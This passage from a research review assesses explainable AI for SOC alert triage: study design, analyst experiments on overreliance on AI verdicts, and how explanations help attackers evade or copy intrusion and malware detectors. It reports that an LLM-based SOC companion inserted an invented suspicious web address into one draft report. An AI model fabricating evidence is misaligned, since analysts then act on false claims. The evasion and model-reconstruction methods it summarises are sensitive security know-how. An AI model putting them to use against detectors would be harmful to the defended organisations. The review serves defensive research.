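Suppose analysts decide 70% of cases correctly with the verdict alone, and the company would adopt explanations if they raised this to 80%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such an improvement (the study's power) at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent decisions in each group is then

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.8\times0.2+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.8-0.7)^2}\approx290$$

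The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

However, 12 decisions by one person aren't independent, because a careful analyst tends to do well on all of them. If $m$ is the number of decisions per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 12 decisions per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1. Each group then needs about 610 decisions, or 51 people, so three groups need 153 people.

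A correlation of 0.1 is plausible, because the spread of scores in the Cry Wolf experiment implies correlations of about 0.06 in one group and 0.12 in the other.

Giving each person more cases reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. A group needs 40 people with 25 cases each, 35 with 50 cases each, and at least 29 however many cases they judge. If everyone judges the same 12 cases, the result may also depend on those cases. It is better to draw each person's set from a larger pool and to use a statistical model that allows for differences between cases as well as between people.

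The calculation above is for overall accuracy. Only three of the 12 verdicts are wrong, so 51 people make 153 decisions that can reveal overreliance. If people follow about 40% of wrong verdicts, the study could reliably detect a change of about 17 percentage points, but probably not a change of 10 points. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 154 people per group. The company should decide which result matters most before recruiting.

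Few SOCs have 51 analysts, let alone 153. A smaller team can have every analyst work both with and without explanations, using different alerts in each condition, with half the analysts starting with explanations. Comparing each analyst's results across the two conditions keeps differences in skill between analysts from affecting the comparison. About 22 people with 12 alerts per condition would be enough, or ten people with about 26. This assumes that explanations help everyone by a similar amount, and that people don't learn something from them that still helps after the explanations are gone.

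Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) published a plan for such a study in January, in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, but hadn't yet run it. Twenty-five graduate students and 15 practitioners would triage alerts with three displays, in an order that varies by participant. One display shows only the detector's label, and another adds its raw confidence. The third shows a corrected confidence figure, a warning when the detector is uncertain, and a recommendation. The score counts each missed attack as ten false alarms, which is sensible if a miss does the organisation about ten times as much harm.

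The plan has some weaknesses. Participants would see the same alerts three times and might remember them. The third display changes several things at once, so a good result wouldn't show which of them helped. The plan also lacks a condition without AI.

The results Chowdhury and Tanvir report come from simulations in which fixed rules replace analysts. The simulated analyst escalates alerts at a confidence of 0.7 or more when shown the raw figures, but at about 0.09 or more when shown the recommended display. For one detector, misses fall from 27,509 to 77, mainly because the second rule escalates far more alerts. The planned study would have to test whether people would follow the recommendation.

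### Testing inside a working SOC

Participants in an experiment know that someone is testing them, and they don't have a queue of other alerts to handle. *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to test a SOC during its normal work. The software combines recordings of attack traffic into a complete attack, adapts the addresses to the organisation's network, and replays it to the SOC's sensors at a chosen time. The analysts don't know what is coming or when. Because the testers know every detail of the attack, they can compare the analysts' report with what happened. The software can also run the test on a separate copy of the SOC, with recorded background traffic.

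Rosso and colleagues tried the method with 124 students in 63 groups, using a university's SOC and recorded traffic. Some groups worked with the default detection rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 rules that were irrelevant at a university, such as those about chat programs. Each group had 50 minutes to find two attacks, one that set off many alerts and one that set off only one serious alert.

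With fewer irrelevant rules, 55% of the groups reported the quieter attack, compared with 28% under the default rules. Reporting rates for the noisier attack did not differ significantly. The method can therefore detect the effect of a fairly small change, which is encouraging for a company that wants to compare a month with explanations to a month without them.

The researchers scored finding an attack separately from explaining it. Groups correctly traced the break-in to a weak password in only ten of their 22 reports on the noisier attack, but they identified the right weakness in 22 of 26 reports on the quieter one. Switching off rules helped groups notice attacks but made no significant difference to how often they identified the weakness in either attack. Explanations could plausibly help people understand attacks without helping them notice more, and a study that recorded only detections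 would miss that benefit.

A live test needs some precautions. The students knew that at least one attack was coming and earned extra credit for finding it, which probably encouraged them to report too much. In a real SOC, someone outside the shift has to know which incident is the test, so that the test doesn't lead anyone to lock a real employee's account.

Injected attacks are also much better for measuring misses than false alarms. Most of the students' reports described something other than the two attacks, but Rosso and colleagues couldn't guarantee that the background traffic was harmless, so some of those reports may have been right. And if the detector misses an injected attack, there may be no alert to explain. The company still needs the planted errors to learn whether explanations make analysts accept a wrong "benign" verdict.

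## What experiments with analysts and other users have found

Few experiments separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the detector's verdict. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) did so with 159 students and found that SHAP made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. Later experiments with security staff have mostly tested explanations combined with other aids, such as a sorted queue with verdicts and written reasons. These combinations often help, but it is much harder to tell what the explanations contribute.

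### Adding SHAP to a confidence score

Weerts and colleagues showed students cases that a random forest had labelled positive and asked whether the label was right. Analysts answer the same question in triage, but these cases were not security alerts. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates used five facts from census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They always saw the model's confidence in the case and its average confidence. They judged ten cases without SHAP scores and then each one again with them.

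The students were right 59% of the time before seeing the SHAP scores and 61% afterwards. A test for equivalence ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. On a separate set of cases, the students rated their mental effort at 4.74 out of 9 without SHAP and 4.81 with it. People who have just given an answer may not want to change it, so the design could understate SHAP's effect.

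The second experiment avoided this problem. Its 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged a model's predictions of pupils' mathematics grades from 13 features. Each participant saw one set of cases with SHAP from the start and another set without it. Again, accuracy did not differ significantly, but the estimate was very imprecise. The 95% interval includes both a fall from 60% to about 42% and a rise to about 80%, so the experiment doesn't show that SHAP makes no difference.

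SHAP scores changed what participants considered. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw the scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with two of the 20 who saw none. Similar shifts appeared in five of the 14 cases. These shifts don't necessarily help, because the score shows only that the model relied on the absences, not that the model was right.

The experiments used only cases the model had labelled positive, so they don't show whether SHAP would help people notice a wrong "benign" label.

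In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared decisions people made without AI, with an AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. The predictions tended to improve accuracy, but they found no conclusive evidence that the explanations improved it further.

Students might lack the expertise to use explanations. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, tested three professional fraud analysts doing their normal work of reviewing online purchases. The shop's model automatically approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, so the analysts see only the uncertain cases. They reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. One condition showed only the transaction data, and another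 added the model's score. The other five showed the data, the score and one type of explanation: SHAP, LIME, TreeInterpreter (another attribution method), random explanations or irrelevant ones.

An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, with the same analysts, had found that explanations improved accuracy. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% of those that analysts really review. It also counted all errors equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real rate and measured the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lost:

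$$PDR=\frac{\sum_{i\in FP}(\beta+\delta\lambda)\,v_i+\sum_{i\in FN}\alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{i\in L}(1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

$FP$ are the legitimate orders the analyst blocked, $FN$ the fraudulent ones the analyst approved, and $L$ all the legitimate orders. Order $i$ is worth $v_i$ dollars, and the customer's future orders are worth $\lambda$ times as much. Blocking a legitimate order loses the sale with probability $\beta$ and the customer's future business with probability $\delta$. Approving a fraudulent order costs $\alpha$ times its value.

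With invented values of $\beta=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$, $\lambda=3$ and $\alpha=2$, blocking a legitimate $100 order costs $80 and approving a fraudulent one costs $200. An accuracy score would weight these two mistakes equally, as it does a missed intrusion and an unnecessary escalation.

On this measure, the researchers found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods added value. They could have missed an effect, because 500 transactions at a fraud rate of 15% include only about 75 frauds. Still, the result shows that a positive finding can disappear when the test becomes more realistic.

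### Where a phishing agent's gains came from

The most informative experiment with security analysts is Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, in which each analyst judged 25 e-mails. One group of 52 analysts worked without AI, a second group of 56 saw verdicts and reasons in a sorted queue, and a third group of 59 saw the sorted queue without either.

According to the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute. This is a calculated figure. The analysts worked through all 25 e-mails, and Bono then worked out how productive they would have been if they had read only the ones the agent called malicious. The product normally works this way, closing the e-mails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone. The calculation is

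$$\text{gain}=\frac{\pi\,\alpha_a/T_a}{p\,\alpha_c/T_c}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of flagged e-mails that are malicious and $p$ is the share in the unsorted queue. The share of malicious e-mails that analysts recognise is $\alpha$, and $T$ is the average time per e-mail, with subscripts for the agent group and the control group.

The agent made no mistakes on the original 93 e-mails, 11 of which were malicious. So $\pi$ is 1, $p$ is about 0.12, and the ratio between them is already about 8.5 before the analysts do anything differently. Their slower reading of flagged e-mails offsets part of this. The headline gain is mostly a consequence of perfect sorting, and it shrinks under less favourable assumptions:

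| Share of e-mails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Gain | Part from hiding harmless e-mails | Part from verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% | 17% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% | 22% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% | 13% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% | 17% |

Bono got the last two columns by applying the same calculation to the group that didn't know about the agent. A SOC could therefore get most of the gain from a detector that ranks e-mails well, without any explanations.

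The remaining 13–22% combines the effects of the verdicts, the written reasons and a note telling analysts how accurate the agent was, so the reasons could account for all of it or none of it. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the reason was in a text file in a folder with the other evidence, and some analysts may never have opened it.

Without the hiding, the agent saved little time. Analysts who saw its verdicts took 50.5 minutes for the whole queue and the control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance. (The trial's table labels these figures as seconds per e-mail, but they only fit the other numbers as minutes for all 25.)

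They spent longer on each malicious e-mail (2.8 minutes compared with 1.9) and slightly less time on harmless ones. Bono takes this as a sign that the agent helped them direct their attention. That may be right, but most of the malicious e-mails came first in their queue, so they may have taken longer because they were still getting used to the task.

### The errors that analysts accepted

Bono gave each analyst one planted false alarm and one planted miss (a malicious e-mail that the agent labeled harmless) to see how they handled the agent's mistakes. The control group judged the same kinds of e-mail without seeing any verdict.

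| Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | With verdicts and reasons | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | Harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly cleared an attack, analysts who used it were far more likely to miss that attack than analysts who worked without it. They weren't significantly more likely to confirm its false alarms, so Bono concludes that they weren't accepting its "malicious" verdicts without checking them.

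The evidence on missed attacks is much stronger than the evidence on false alarms. Each analyst had one planted miss, so 46% is about 26 of 56 analysts and 17% is about nine of 52, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. For false alarms, the rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points fewer to 25 points more, so the trial can't rule out that the agent led analysts to confirm many more false alarms. The difference between the two effects, 29 points and 6 points, is only borderline significant.

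Still, the contrast is plausible. A "malicious" verdict gives an analyst something specific to check, such as a suspicious link, whereas after a "harmless" verdict there seems to be nothing left to do, and searching for a hidden problem is usually wasted effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI.

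The analysts had reason to trust the agent. Bono had told them that 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct, and in their queue 19 of the 20 were. On those 19 e-mails, the verdicts prevented about four false alarms per analyst, but following the agent also led to an extra 0.29 missed attacks per analyst. By these figures, following the agent is better unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, which it can easily be when a phishing e-mail gives someone access to the company's network.

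Bono draws the opposite conclusion from the same result and sees little point in showing analysts the e-mails the agent has cleared if they mostly agree with it. But analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54% of the planted misses, and they would have caught none if those e-mails had been hidden. Reading the 20 cleared e-mails took each analyst about 36 minutes, or about 67 minutes per attack caught. Some organisations would consider that time well spent, especially for the mailboxes of staff who approve payments.

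Bono made sure that the reasons given for the planted errors didn't obviously conflict with the e-mails, whereas the reason given for a real mistake might reveal the error. Microsoft also ran the trial on its own product, which is a reason for caution about the productivity figures but makes the unflattering result on missed attacks more believable.

Another vendor-backed experiment found benefits. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that 148 SOC and incident-response staff investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. One group used ordinary tools, and the other used an AI platform from Dropzone AI, which produced the study with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The Alliance's *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed, and Consistency*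 (2025) reports that the AI-assisted group was 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. Because the experiment compared a whole platform with manual work, it can't show whether the platform's explanations mattered.

### Showing analysts fewer features

Explanations might help more if people had less to read. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that selects which groups of features, such as packet counts or timing, to show for each alert. The assistant learned to select them by imitating earlier investigations by simulated analysts.

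Thirteen people took part, and only one had used an IDS before. They assigned each network alert to one of six classes, four of which were attacks, under three conditions: with all the features, with only the features ContextBuddy selected, and with the option to switch between the two. Each condition had four alerts. The detector classified two correctly with high confidence, raised a false alarm on another and missed an attack in the fourth.

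| | All features | ContextBuddy's selection | Switching allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Correct on the false alarm | 0% | 53.8% | 0% |
| Time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |
| Rated trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Rated confidence in own answer | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |

Participants seem to have had SHAP explanations in every condition, including the one with all the features, since they rated their trust in the explanations and their use of them in each. The experiment therefore tests the selection of information and can't show whether SHAP is better than no explanation. The selection also changed the explanations, because ContextBuddy uses a separate classifier for each combination of features.

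The improvement from 65.4% to 86.5% is 11 more correct answers out of 52, and seven of those 11 were about a false alarm. ContextBuddy's classifier was right about one of the study's three false alarms, so those seven people may have seen that one and followed the evidence. The result still has some value, but it rests on very few alerts.

When participants could switch back to all the features, the benefit disappeared. They said the two views felt like two versions of the assistant that disagreed on difficult alerts. But this condition always came last, so fatigue may have contributed. Experienced analysts might also use the extra features better than beginners.

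Trust ratings fell slightly while accuracy rose, so anyone choosing a display by its trust ratings would have chosen the worse one, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals.

### Four formats compared

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, by Mona Rajhans of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compares four explanation formats. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each format. The hybrid format first showed a confidence bar, and participants could then open a written rationale.

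| Format | Correct | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 23% |

Participants gave correct answers more often with counterfactuals than with written rationales, by seven percentage points, but they took 4.5 seconds longer per alert and felt they were doing more work. That seems reasonable, since they could move sliders to see how the recommendation would change. A designer might accept the extra time for the gain in accuracy.

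The hybrid format scored 82%, while its two components scored 65% and 71% separately. The study offers no clear explanation for the increase. The difference between the hybrid format and counterfactuals wasn't significant, so the table doesn't show that the hybrid is best.

Every condition included an explanation or a confidence bar, so the study can rank formats but can't show that any of them is better than a verdict alone. Rajhans also warns that written rationales made novices rely too much on the AI, but the results can't show this because they don't separate correct recommendations from wrong ones.

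The trust scores are even harder to use because they come from a "Schaffer & Barlow" scale, and the reference list contains no work by either person. The same list attributes *Johnny 2*, which Garfinkel and Miller published in 2005, to Whitten and Tygar in 1999. These errors don't invalidate the accuracy figures, but a team should want a replication before redesigning its dashboard around them.

### Right decisions without the right cause

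In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues tested how well analysts perform without AI. They gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six cases from its own records, containing 24 alarms and more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to classify each case and explain its cause in writing.

| Outcome | Decisions out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Right decision, right cause | 22 |
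| Right decision, wrong or vague cause | 35 |
| Right decision, no cause given | 3 |
| Wrong or missing decision | 12 |

The often-quoted 39% is the 22 correct explanations as a share of the 57 right decisions that came with one. As a share of all 72 decisions, it is 31%. (The study's results for individual analysts add up to 23 correct explanations, so one of its tables is off by one.)

Although 83% of the decisions were right, calling every case a false alarm would have scored 67%, because four of the six cases were false alarms. The label on one of those four is debatable. The case involved routine Windows traffic, but according to a footnote, the machine should never have produced that traffic and the case was "a true alarm". Relabelling it would reduce the share of right decisions to 75%.

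In two of the cases, explaining the alert required facts about the monitored network that a SHAP chart wouldn't have supplied. All 12 analysts recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight gave the right cause, because the SOC's asset database identified the scanner. Eleven correctly dismissed an alert about developers' traffic, but only one could give the reason, which was a firewall rule specific to that company's developers.

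Analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the asset database, where they couldn't find it in time. The best performers compared several log fields with the asset database. Neither experience nor self-confidence predicted good explanations, and one of the three weakest analysts was very confident and finished in 18 minutes.

Some analysts may have known the cause but written it down badly, since they rarely have to justify decisions in this form. The exercise had no AI condition, so it can't show that explanations would help. But it suggests that a tool could be useful without changing the number of right decisions, if it helped more analysts understand what had happened and tell the next shift.

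### An AI companion on live tickets

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students joined a university SOC as Tier 1 analysts for about 14 months and built an AI companion based on the work they observed. The companion looks up the addresses, devices and users in an alert, then drafts a report with a verdict, evidence and a recommendation. It ran mostly on a 30-billion-parameter language model inside the SOC, so no sensitive data had to leave the network.

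Between late April and the end of July 2026, six other analysts used the tool on 108 tickets, with three of them handling 100. They reused at least part of the draft's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%. On 34 tickets they deleted the draft's recommendation and advised no action, often while keeping nearly all of its investigation.

Analysts changed 26 of the companion's 40 "uncertain" verdicts to benign. Fifteen of these involved the same alert about a tunnelling service, which is ordinary on a network where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the information wasn't in any of the companion's data sources.

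#### Evidence that analysts could check

At first the companion reported its lookups as text. Analysts were reluctant to rely on this, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. They used the companion on only three tickets in the first four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the source pages. Use began to rise, reaching 48% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the tickets that had them.

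A screenshot lets an analyst check a claim in seconds, and a text-only model can't invent one. Unlike a feature attribution, though, it doesn't show how the model reached its verdict. Screenshots probably explain some of the increase, although analysts were also getting used to the tool, and the researchers later improved the layout of its reports. The three tickets from beforehand are too few for a proper baseline.

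The companion included one invented detail in a draft, a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. An analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

#### Accepting "benign" again

The verdict counts show a pattern similar to the one in Bono's trial. Analysts lowered eight of the companion's 30 "malicious" verdicts, seven of them to benign, but accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Those 38 may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody independently checked the tickets, so an attack that both the companion and the analyst missed would look the same as a correct "benign" verdict.

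The reuse figures have the same problem, because they would count both an analyst who checked a good draft and one who pasted a bad draft without reading it as reusing the text. Banstola and colleagues take the edits as reassurance that analysts didn't trust the companion blindly. They are right about the "malicious" and uncertain verdicts, where the edits are clear.

The claimed time saving of 30–50% relies on analysts' own estimates, as nobody timed them working by hand. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket with the companion and estimated about 15 without it. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes with it, but estimated that manual work took eight minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The measured times include interruptions, so they may overstate the work involved, but analysts also chose which tickets to use the companion on.

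### Accuracy, speed and overreliance

| Study | Participants | What differed | Main result | Effect of explanations alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weerts and colleagues | 159 students | SHAP added to a confidence score | 59% correct without, 61% with (first experiment) | Tested, no meaningful gain in the first experiment |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | 3 fraud analysts | Explanations added to a risk score | No evidence of better decisions | Tested, none found |
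| Bono | 167 security analysts | Sorted queue, then verdicts and reasons | 3.1 to 6.5 times as many attacks found per minute, but 46% of planted misses accepted | Mixed with verdicts |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 SOC and response staff | Whole AI platform | 22–29% more accurate, 45–61% faster | Mixed with everything else |
| Singh and colleagues | 13 people, 12 new to IDS | Selection of features | 65.4% correct with all features, 86.5% with the selection | SHAP apparently always present |
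| Rajhans | 12 analysts, 12 students | Format of the explanation | 65% to 82% correct | No condition without one |
| Moosmann and colleagues | 12 SOC analysts | Nothing, no AI | 83% of decisions right, 31% with the right cause | Not tested |
| Banstola and colleagues | 6 SOC analysts, 108 tickets | Nothing, no control group | Text reused on 91% of tickets, verdict kept on 67% | Not tested |

Studies that isolated the effect of explanations found no clear improvement in accuracy, but none of them used intrusion alerts, so SHAP might do better in a SOC. The studies that found large improvements did not isolate that effect. In the security studies, the gains more likely came from giving analysts less to look through. Bono's agent saved them from reviewing harmless e-mails, and ContextBuddy saved them from reviewing irrelevant features. The analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise needed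 similar help, because the facts they wanted were buried among thousands of log entries. A company choosing between a SHAP chart and better sorting of its alerts would be safer investing in the sorting.

There is less evidence on speed. ContextBuddy cut the time per alert by 24% in a small group of beginners, and Dropzone AI's platform was faster than manual work. Bono's analysts took about as long as the control group when both read the whole queue. An explanation takes time to read, so it can save time only if it replaces another step, such as the lookups the SOC companion did for its users.

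Most of the evidence on overreliance comes from Bono's trial, the only study to report separately what security analysts did with verdicts known to be wrong. The harm was clearest when the agent had judged an attack benign. The SOC companion's 38 unchallenged "benign" verdicts are consistent with that result but don't confirm it. Most other studies of explanations focus on alerts that have already fired, when an analyst is at least looking for a problem.

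## How an explanation can help an attacker evade the detector

Explanations have not clearly made analysts more accurate, so a SOC should also consider their risks. One is that an attacker could learn from them how to evade the detector. Researchers have used explanations to evade malware and network detectors, sometimes in more than 90% of cases. In most of these experiments, though, the attackers generated the explanations themselves, so the results are weaker evidence than they seem of the risk of showing explanations to analysts.

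### The threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Here it has to cover who sees the explanations, how an outsider could get them, what else the attacker knows, and how many inputs the attacker can test. The answers differ a lot between the people who might want to get past the VPN detector:

| Attacker | Explanations they see | What else they know | Inputs they can test |
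|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the internet | None | Perhaps the name of the product | A few, each one a real attack attempt |
| Customer of the same vendor | Those for their own traffic | The verdicts, and perhaps the scores and features | Many, without alerting the target |
| Thief with an analyst's password | Those for real alerts | Whatever the analyst's screen shows | Few before somebody notices |
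| Dishonest maintainer | All | Everything | Unlimited |

Explanations also reach people other than the analyst. The analyst may paste one into a ticket or an e-mail to the account holder, and a company that monitors networks for several clients may show explanations to all of them.

A query is an input that an attacker submits to learn how the detector responds. Someone with a copy of a malware scanner can run thousands of queries on their own computer. On a live network, each query is suspicious traffic, and the sender doesn't see the IDS's verdict. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) argues for testing attacks that involve very little interaction with the detector, because an attacker who makes many queries is easier to notice.

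In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the detector, while in a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the output. The term "black-box" is rather loose, because the output may be an exact score or just a label, and a score reveals much more.

### Counterfactuals and evasion solve the same problem

A counterfactual names a change that would alter the detector's verdict, and an attacker who wants to evade the detector is looking for such a change. Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues, in *When Explanations Help Attackers*, write the evasion problem as

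$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x),\quad x+\delta\in C$$

where $x$ is the record, $\delta$ the change, $f$ the detector's verdict and $C$ the set of permitted records. With an alert as $x$, the same formula defines the smallest counterfactual. Only $C$ has to differ. For an explanation, the changed record just has to make sense to the reader, whereas for evasion the attacker must be able to produce it with an attack that still works.

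Some counterfactuals are therefore useless to an attacker. If the VPN alert included a counterfactual showing that a transfer of 40 megabytes would have gone unnoticed, an attacker who wanted all 3.8 gigabytes would still not know how to take them undetected. A counterfactual that names something easy to change helps an attacker much more, and researchers usually recommend this kind for ordinary users.

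Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, used the search for evasion to produce explanations. They took connections that a detector had misclassified and looked for the smallest change that would correct the verdict:

$$\min_{\hat x}\ (\hat x-x_0)^{T}Q\,(\hat x-x_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_k p(y=k\mid\hat x)=\hat y,\quad x_{\min}\le\hat x\le x_{\max}$$

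Here $x_0$ is the misclassified connection, $\hat x$ is its changed version, and $\hat y$ is the correct class. The matrix $Q$ weights the change to each feature. The explanation is the difference between $x_0$ and $\hat x$.

They tried this on NSL-KDD with a linear detector and a small neural network, which classified 93.6% and 95.5% of the test records correctly. The normal connections that the neural network had mistaken for denial-of-service attacks all had a duration of zero, which the search increased. The changes were so small that the original and modified records overlapped in a plot.

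To use this explanation method for evasion, an attacker only has to start from a detected attack and set the target class to "normal". Marino and colleagues point this out and suggest using it to assess a detector's vulnerability. Even without that step, their explanations of missed attacks would interest an attacker because they describe what the detector overlooks. But the search's only constraint was to keep each feature within its range in the training data, so some of the changed records may describe impossible traffic.

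### Reconstructing the detector from its explanations

Explanations can also help an attacker build a copy of the detector. The attacker can then test attacks on the copy without anyone noticing.

The simplest case is a linear detector, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with $d$ features. Its gradient, the list of slopes that some explanation methods display, is $w$ at every input. An attacker can therefore read all the weights from one gradient explanation and then calculate $b$ from one score. An attacker who sees only scores must solve for $d+1$ unknowns, which takes $d+1$ queries that each add new information.

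Suppose the detector adds 0.05, 0.03 for each failed login and 0.1 for each gigabyte sent. Without explanations, three queries are enough:

- No failed logins and no data score 0.05, which is $b$.
- Ten failed logins and no data score 0.35, so each login adds 0.03.
- No failed logins and one gigabyte score 0.15, so each gigabyte adds 0.1.

A SHAP chart can reveal the same weights. For a linear detector, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. If the chart shows +0.42 for 14 failed logins and the attacker knows that the baseline is zero, the attacker can work out that each failed login adds 0.03 to the detector's score.

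With two features, the explanation saves the attacker one query. Reconstructing a linear detector with 122 inputs, the number in Mane and Rao's network, would take 123 scores, or one gradient and one score.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) extended this to neural networks. They proved that an attacker who sees gradients and scores needs on the order of $h\log h$ queries to reconstruct a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units, regardless of the number of features $d$. The proof assumes that the units' weight vectors are linearly independent. The version of their method that uses only scores needs about $d$ times as many queries.

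The proof uses the fact that such a network is linear within each region of the input space, so its gradient is constant inside a region and jumps at the border. The size of the jump gives the weights of the hidden unit responsible. One jump per unit recovers the weights up to their signs, and a second step finds the signs.

The experiments used image classifiers. Reconstructing a single-layer model with 784 inputs took one gradient query, compared with 784 ordinary queries. A copy of a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. For two much larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold, and they hardly helped when the copy of one network used the other's architecture. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, gave practically no protection.

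The attackers in these experiments could choose any input and received the gradient for every pixel. An analyst's screen shows far less information, and might have only five rounded scores for an alert the attacker didn't choose. Many intrusion detectors are also built from decision trees, which have no useful gradients, although SHAP works on them. The experiments are a good reason not to offer unlimited explanations to anyone who submits an input, but they don't show that an attacker could rebuild a network detector from a few leaked screenshots.

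Counterfactuals can also help an attacker copy a model, because each one lies close to the boundary between two verdicts. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses this attack mathematically. However, if the attacker trains the copy on counterfactuals as if they were ordinary examples, its boundary tends to be in the wrong place.

Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac applied these concerns to security models in 2021 and presented the work again in the Signal Processing Society's *Adversarial XAI methods in Cybersecurity* (2023). They considered how counterfactual explanations could help an attacker evade a detector, copy a model or breach privacy. A typical privacy breach is finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a vendor trains on clients' incidents, this could reveal that a client had suffered a certain attack.

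### Experiments on malware and network detectors

In *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020) assumed an attacker who knows some of the detector's features and sees only its verdicts. The attacker trains a surrogate model to imitate the detector, then uses explanations of the surrogate to decide which features of a malicious file to change. They used a set of decision trees as the detector and a neural network as the surrogate, and compared four explanation methods with a random ranking of the features.

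| What the surrogate shares with the detector | Evasion with explanations | Evasion with a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and features | 37.7% | 36.4% |
| Features only | 34–35% | 11.5% |
| About a third of the features | 34% | 0.1% |

The choice of explanation method made almost no difference. Explanations added just over one percentage point for the best-informed attacker but about 34 for the worst-informed. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that explanations help attackers most in realistic conditions, when the attacker knows little.

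It isn't clear why the random ranking does so much worse in the last column, though, since it doesn't depend on what the surrogate has learned and only the training data differ. Part of the gap may come from some other feature of the set-up. The attacker could also keep testing a file until the verdict changed, which is realistic for a scanner on the attacker's own computer but not for an online service that limits queries.

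The method works only if the surrogate and the detector rely on similar features. In this experiment they did. The correlation between their feature rankings was 0.64 to 0.68, even though the two models had different training data and shared only some features. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' comparisons on network traffic, the correlation averaged only about 0.3, so a surrogate's explanations may be a poorer guide to a network detector.

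In a first study, *XAI-driven adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (2024), Okada, Jmila and colleagues tested whether explanations help to disguise real network traffic, assuming full access to the detector. They altered attacks in a working network and report that these escaped detection completely and still had their malicious effect.

In the second study, *Xai-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (Okada, Jmila and colleagues, 2025), the attacker needs only the detector's inputs and scores. The researchers tried password guessing and the injection of scripts into a web page against detectors built from two public datasets. The evasion rate was 95.7% in one of the four combinations of attack and dataset and 100% in the other three, and the altered attacks still worked.

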